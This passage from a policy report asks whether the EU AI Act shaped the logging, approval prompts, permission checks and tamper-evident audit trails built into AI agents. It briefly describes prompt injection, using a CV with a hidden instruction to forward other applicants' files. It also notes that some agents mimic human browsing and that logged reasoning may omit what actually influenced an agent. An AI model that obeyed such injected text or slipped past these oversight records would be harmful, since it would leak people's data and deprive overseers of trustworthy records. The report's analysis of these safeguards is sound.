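PunkGo uses a Merkle tree, a variation on the simple chain. It combines the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one fingerprint is left. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000 entries takes 14 fingerprints, or 448 bytes. Recording an action typically took 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and the software handled about 400 actions a second. When Zhang altered the third of five entries directly in the database, the check detected the change.

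PunkGo records what the agent reports, without confirming that it happened. It doesn't log actions it refuses, so the log won't show an attempt to change a forbidden file. Anyone with full control of the computer can also rebuild the log. On a personal computer that person is usually the user, so a developer sued by the user could dispute the record unless someone else held a copy of the fingerprint.

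The AI Act may have inspired PunkGo's design, but it doesn't require it. Zhang cites Articles 12, 14 and 19 of the Act, on logging, human oversight and keeping logs, and calls the lack of verifiable records a "regulatory liability". But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so many of PunkGo's intended users would have no duty to keep a log. Zhang also mentions fines of up to 7% of turnover, which apply to prohibited uses of AI and not to poor logging.

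Kaptein and colleagues propose checking each action against everything the agent has already done. For example, a recruitment agent might be allowed to read an applicant's medical certificate and to email an outside interviewer. Emailing the interviewer after reading the certificate could leak health data, and ordinary permissions wouldn't prevent this because they usually apply to each action separately.

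In their design, each rule *j* gives a probability *πⱼ* that the next action would break it. The software combines these into a single score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

If a rule on sensitive data gives 0.8 and another rule gives 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.82. Depending on the score, the software allows the action, pauses it for a correction or human approval, or blocks it. The formula treats the rules as independent, so several mild warnings can add up to a block. The existing version was made by Kyvvu, where some of the researchers work. Its numbers are severity ratings and have not yet been tested as probabilities.

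Kaptein and colleagues link their design to Articles 9 and 12 to 16 of the AI Act and say it was "developed with these requirements in view". This is an unusually clear statement of a legal motive. The design affects both what an agent may do and what it records. They did not measure how much time it adds, but they expect this to be modest compared with the time the language model takes.

Surapani and colleagues put security first. They are especially concerned about prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions from an attacker. For example, a CV could contain a hidden instruction to forward the other applicants' files. Their proposed architecture gives each agent its own identity, limits the authority a person passes to it, checks every tool call against those limits and records the outcome. They did not measure the overhead of their design.

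They say their architecture may help companies comply with Articles 12 to 14, but stress that no regulation requires it. They also cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

The law's influence is easier to see in smaller design choices. *Mandato* (2026) describes a log that can store fingerprints of sensitive values instead of the values themselves, to meet the GDPR's data minimisation rule. In its intended final version, an accredited provider would also seal the log at intervals. Under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic signatures and seals, the sealed data would then be presumed unaltered. *aiAuthZ* can make old personal data unreadable without breaking the chain. An engineer who only wanted to find bugs would have little reason to add any of these features.

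### Permission prompts and traces in products

Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes the controls in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent must ask for approval to use some types of tools but not others, which Anthropic says is meant "to balance power and safety". Users can tell it not to ask again, and companies can set rules for all their developers. OpenAI's Codex also combines approval prompts with a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections the agent can reach.

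Developers who build on Claude can add hooks, their own code that runs at set points, such as just before a tool call. A guide on HexDocs, adapted from the official documentation, suggests using hooks to block destructive commands, require approval for database writes, or log every tool call "for compliance, debugging, or analytics".

Trace formats also serve several purposes. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for monitoring software, includes conventions for recording model and tool calls. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, defines an audit format for agents with hash chaining. Zhao describes another IETF draft that requires tamper-evident records, but a log with only its minimum fields could show that an agent sent an email without including details such as the recipient.

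The features of agents on sale vary widely. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with developers.

| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed traces of actions, with visible chain of thought | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reach a usage limit | 12 |
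| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI system | 21 |

These figures cover what companies document publicly, so a company may keep internal logs that the survey missed. For many business products, Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether customers can monitor individual runs.

Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, tested Agentverse, a platform with more than 36,000 registered agents. They found that it kept logs only for a limited recent period and offered no way to search them.

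Confirmation gates mostly protect against immediate damage. Staufer and colleagues found that coding agents ask before editing files or running commands, while some browser agents ask only before risky steps such as logging in or paying. Perplexity's Comet browser had no comparable gates. HubSpot's agents require approval by default, but those that start automatically can run without it. These gates seem meant to prevent security breaches and expensive mistakes, and they don't follow the AI Act's high-risk categories.

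### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore launched a governance framework specifically for agents on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Surapani and colleagues report that it lists traceability and auditability as requirements. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents supplied by others, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

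According to Mayer Brown (2026), the framework recommends logging an agent's planning and reasoning so that people can verify them. Article 12 of the AI Act does not mention planning or reasoning. The framework also recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible, setting checkpoints for human approval, and conducting regular audits to guard against reviewers trusting the agent too readily.

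Following this advice would not guarantee a faithful explanation, because logged reasoning may leave out what influenced the agent. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, summarise discussions among 30 experts and conclude that logs and explanations are not enough for compliance by themselves. They must match the system's behaviour, suit their readers, and be connected to someone's duties and power to intervene.

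Singapore's framework can't have caused the features in the Index, because the survey closed three weeks before it launched. Part of the framework's guidance recommends approval prompts and traces, which some developers were already using.

### Legal and commercial motives compared

Most features of these agents have a good explanation apart from the law.

| Feature | Reason to build it without a legal duty | Evidence of a legal motive |
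|---|---|---|
| Traces of tool calls | Finding bugs and monitoring performance | Compliance is one of several uses in the Claude guide |
| Approval prompts | Preventing damage and unwanted payments | Weak: Anthropic's stated purpose is to balance power and safety |
| Rules that consider earlier steps | Preventing data leaks | Strong: Kaptein and colleagues designed theirs with the AI Act in view |
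| Tamper-evident logs | Stopping an attacker from hiding evidence | Moderate: Zhang cites the Act, which doesn't require this technique |
| Erasing data without breaking the log | Limiting the harm from a data breach | Strong: *aiAuthZ* aims to reconcile erasure requests with a complete audit history |
| Accredited seals | Few | Strong: *Mandato* seeks the legal presumption of integrity |

The strongest evidence comes from research systems, not widely used products. Researchers may also mention a new law partly because it is an easy way to show that their work matters. *Agent Flight Recorder* quotes a much more practical motive for one tamper-evident logging project: "logs are scattered, postmortems are hard".

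Customer demand is another likely cause. Kaptein and colleagues cite a 2026 KPMG survey in which 75% of leaders at large companies named security, compliance and auditability as the most critical requirements for using agents. In the Index, only five agents had no documented compliance standards, such as the security certifications business customers often request, while ten had no documented AI safety framework. But customers may ask for audit records because they are regulated themselves, as JPMorgan Chase's letter to its suppliers suggests. Some of this demand may therefore be an indirect effect of the law.

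The timing of releases doesn't show whether the law led developers to add controls. Developers released or substantially updated 24 of the 30 agents in 2024 and 2025, long before the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act apply. They may have been preparing for the Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, but in those years models also became much more capable and agents came into widespread use for the first time, which gave developers plenty of other reasons to add controls.

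Differences between countries are only weak evidence of the law's effect. Of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, one had a documented safety framework and one had documented compliance standards, both much lower shares than among the other agents. Staufer and colleagues warn that the Chinese companies may comply without publishing the details. The European companies show no consistent pattern. The German company n8n had no documented way to stop its agents, while the Norwegian company Opera offered a mode for watching its agent in real time. Many of these agents are also sold abroad, so it is hard to tell from a company's home country which laws its product must follow.

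The postponement of the high-risk rules could have provided a better test, but little public evidence shows how it affected developers' plans. Zhang, like Kaptein and colleagues, wrote in early 2026 and expected the rules to apply that August. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), which describes memory software for agents, notes the delay until December 2027. The software still includes a hash-chained log and an AI Act checklist, though the checklist produces no compliance result until someone supplies details such as the system's intended use. This single example doesn't show whether other developers delayed similar features.

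Disclosure may soon show the law's effect on agent design more clearly than logging does. In August 2026, the AI Act began to require that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Before then, the Index had found no documented default disclosure for 21 of its 30 agents. Disclosure does little for debugging or security, and some companies would rather their agents passed for ordinary users. Six of the 30 identified themselves to websites in ways that mimic human browsing. If a later survey finds many more agents disclosing that they are AI, especially in versions sold in Europe, the law will be the most likely reason.
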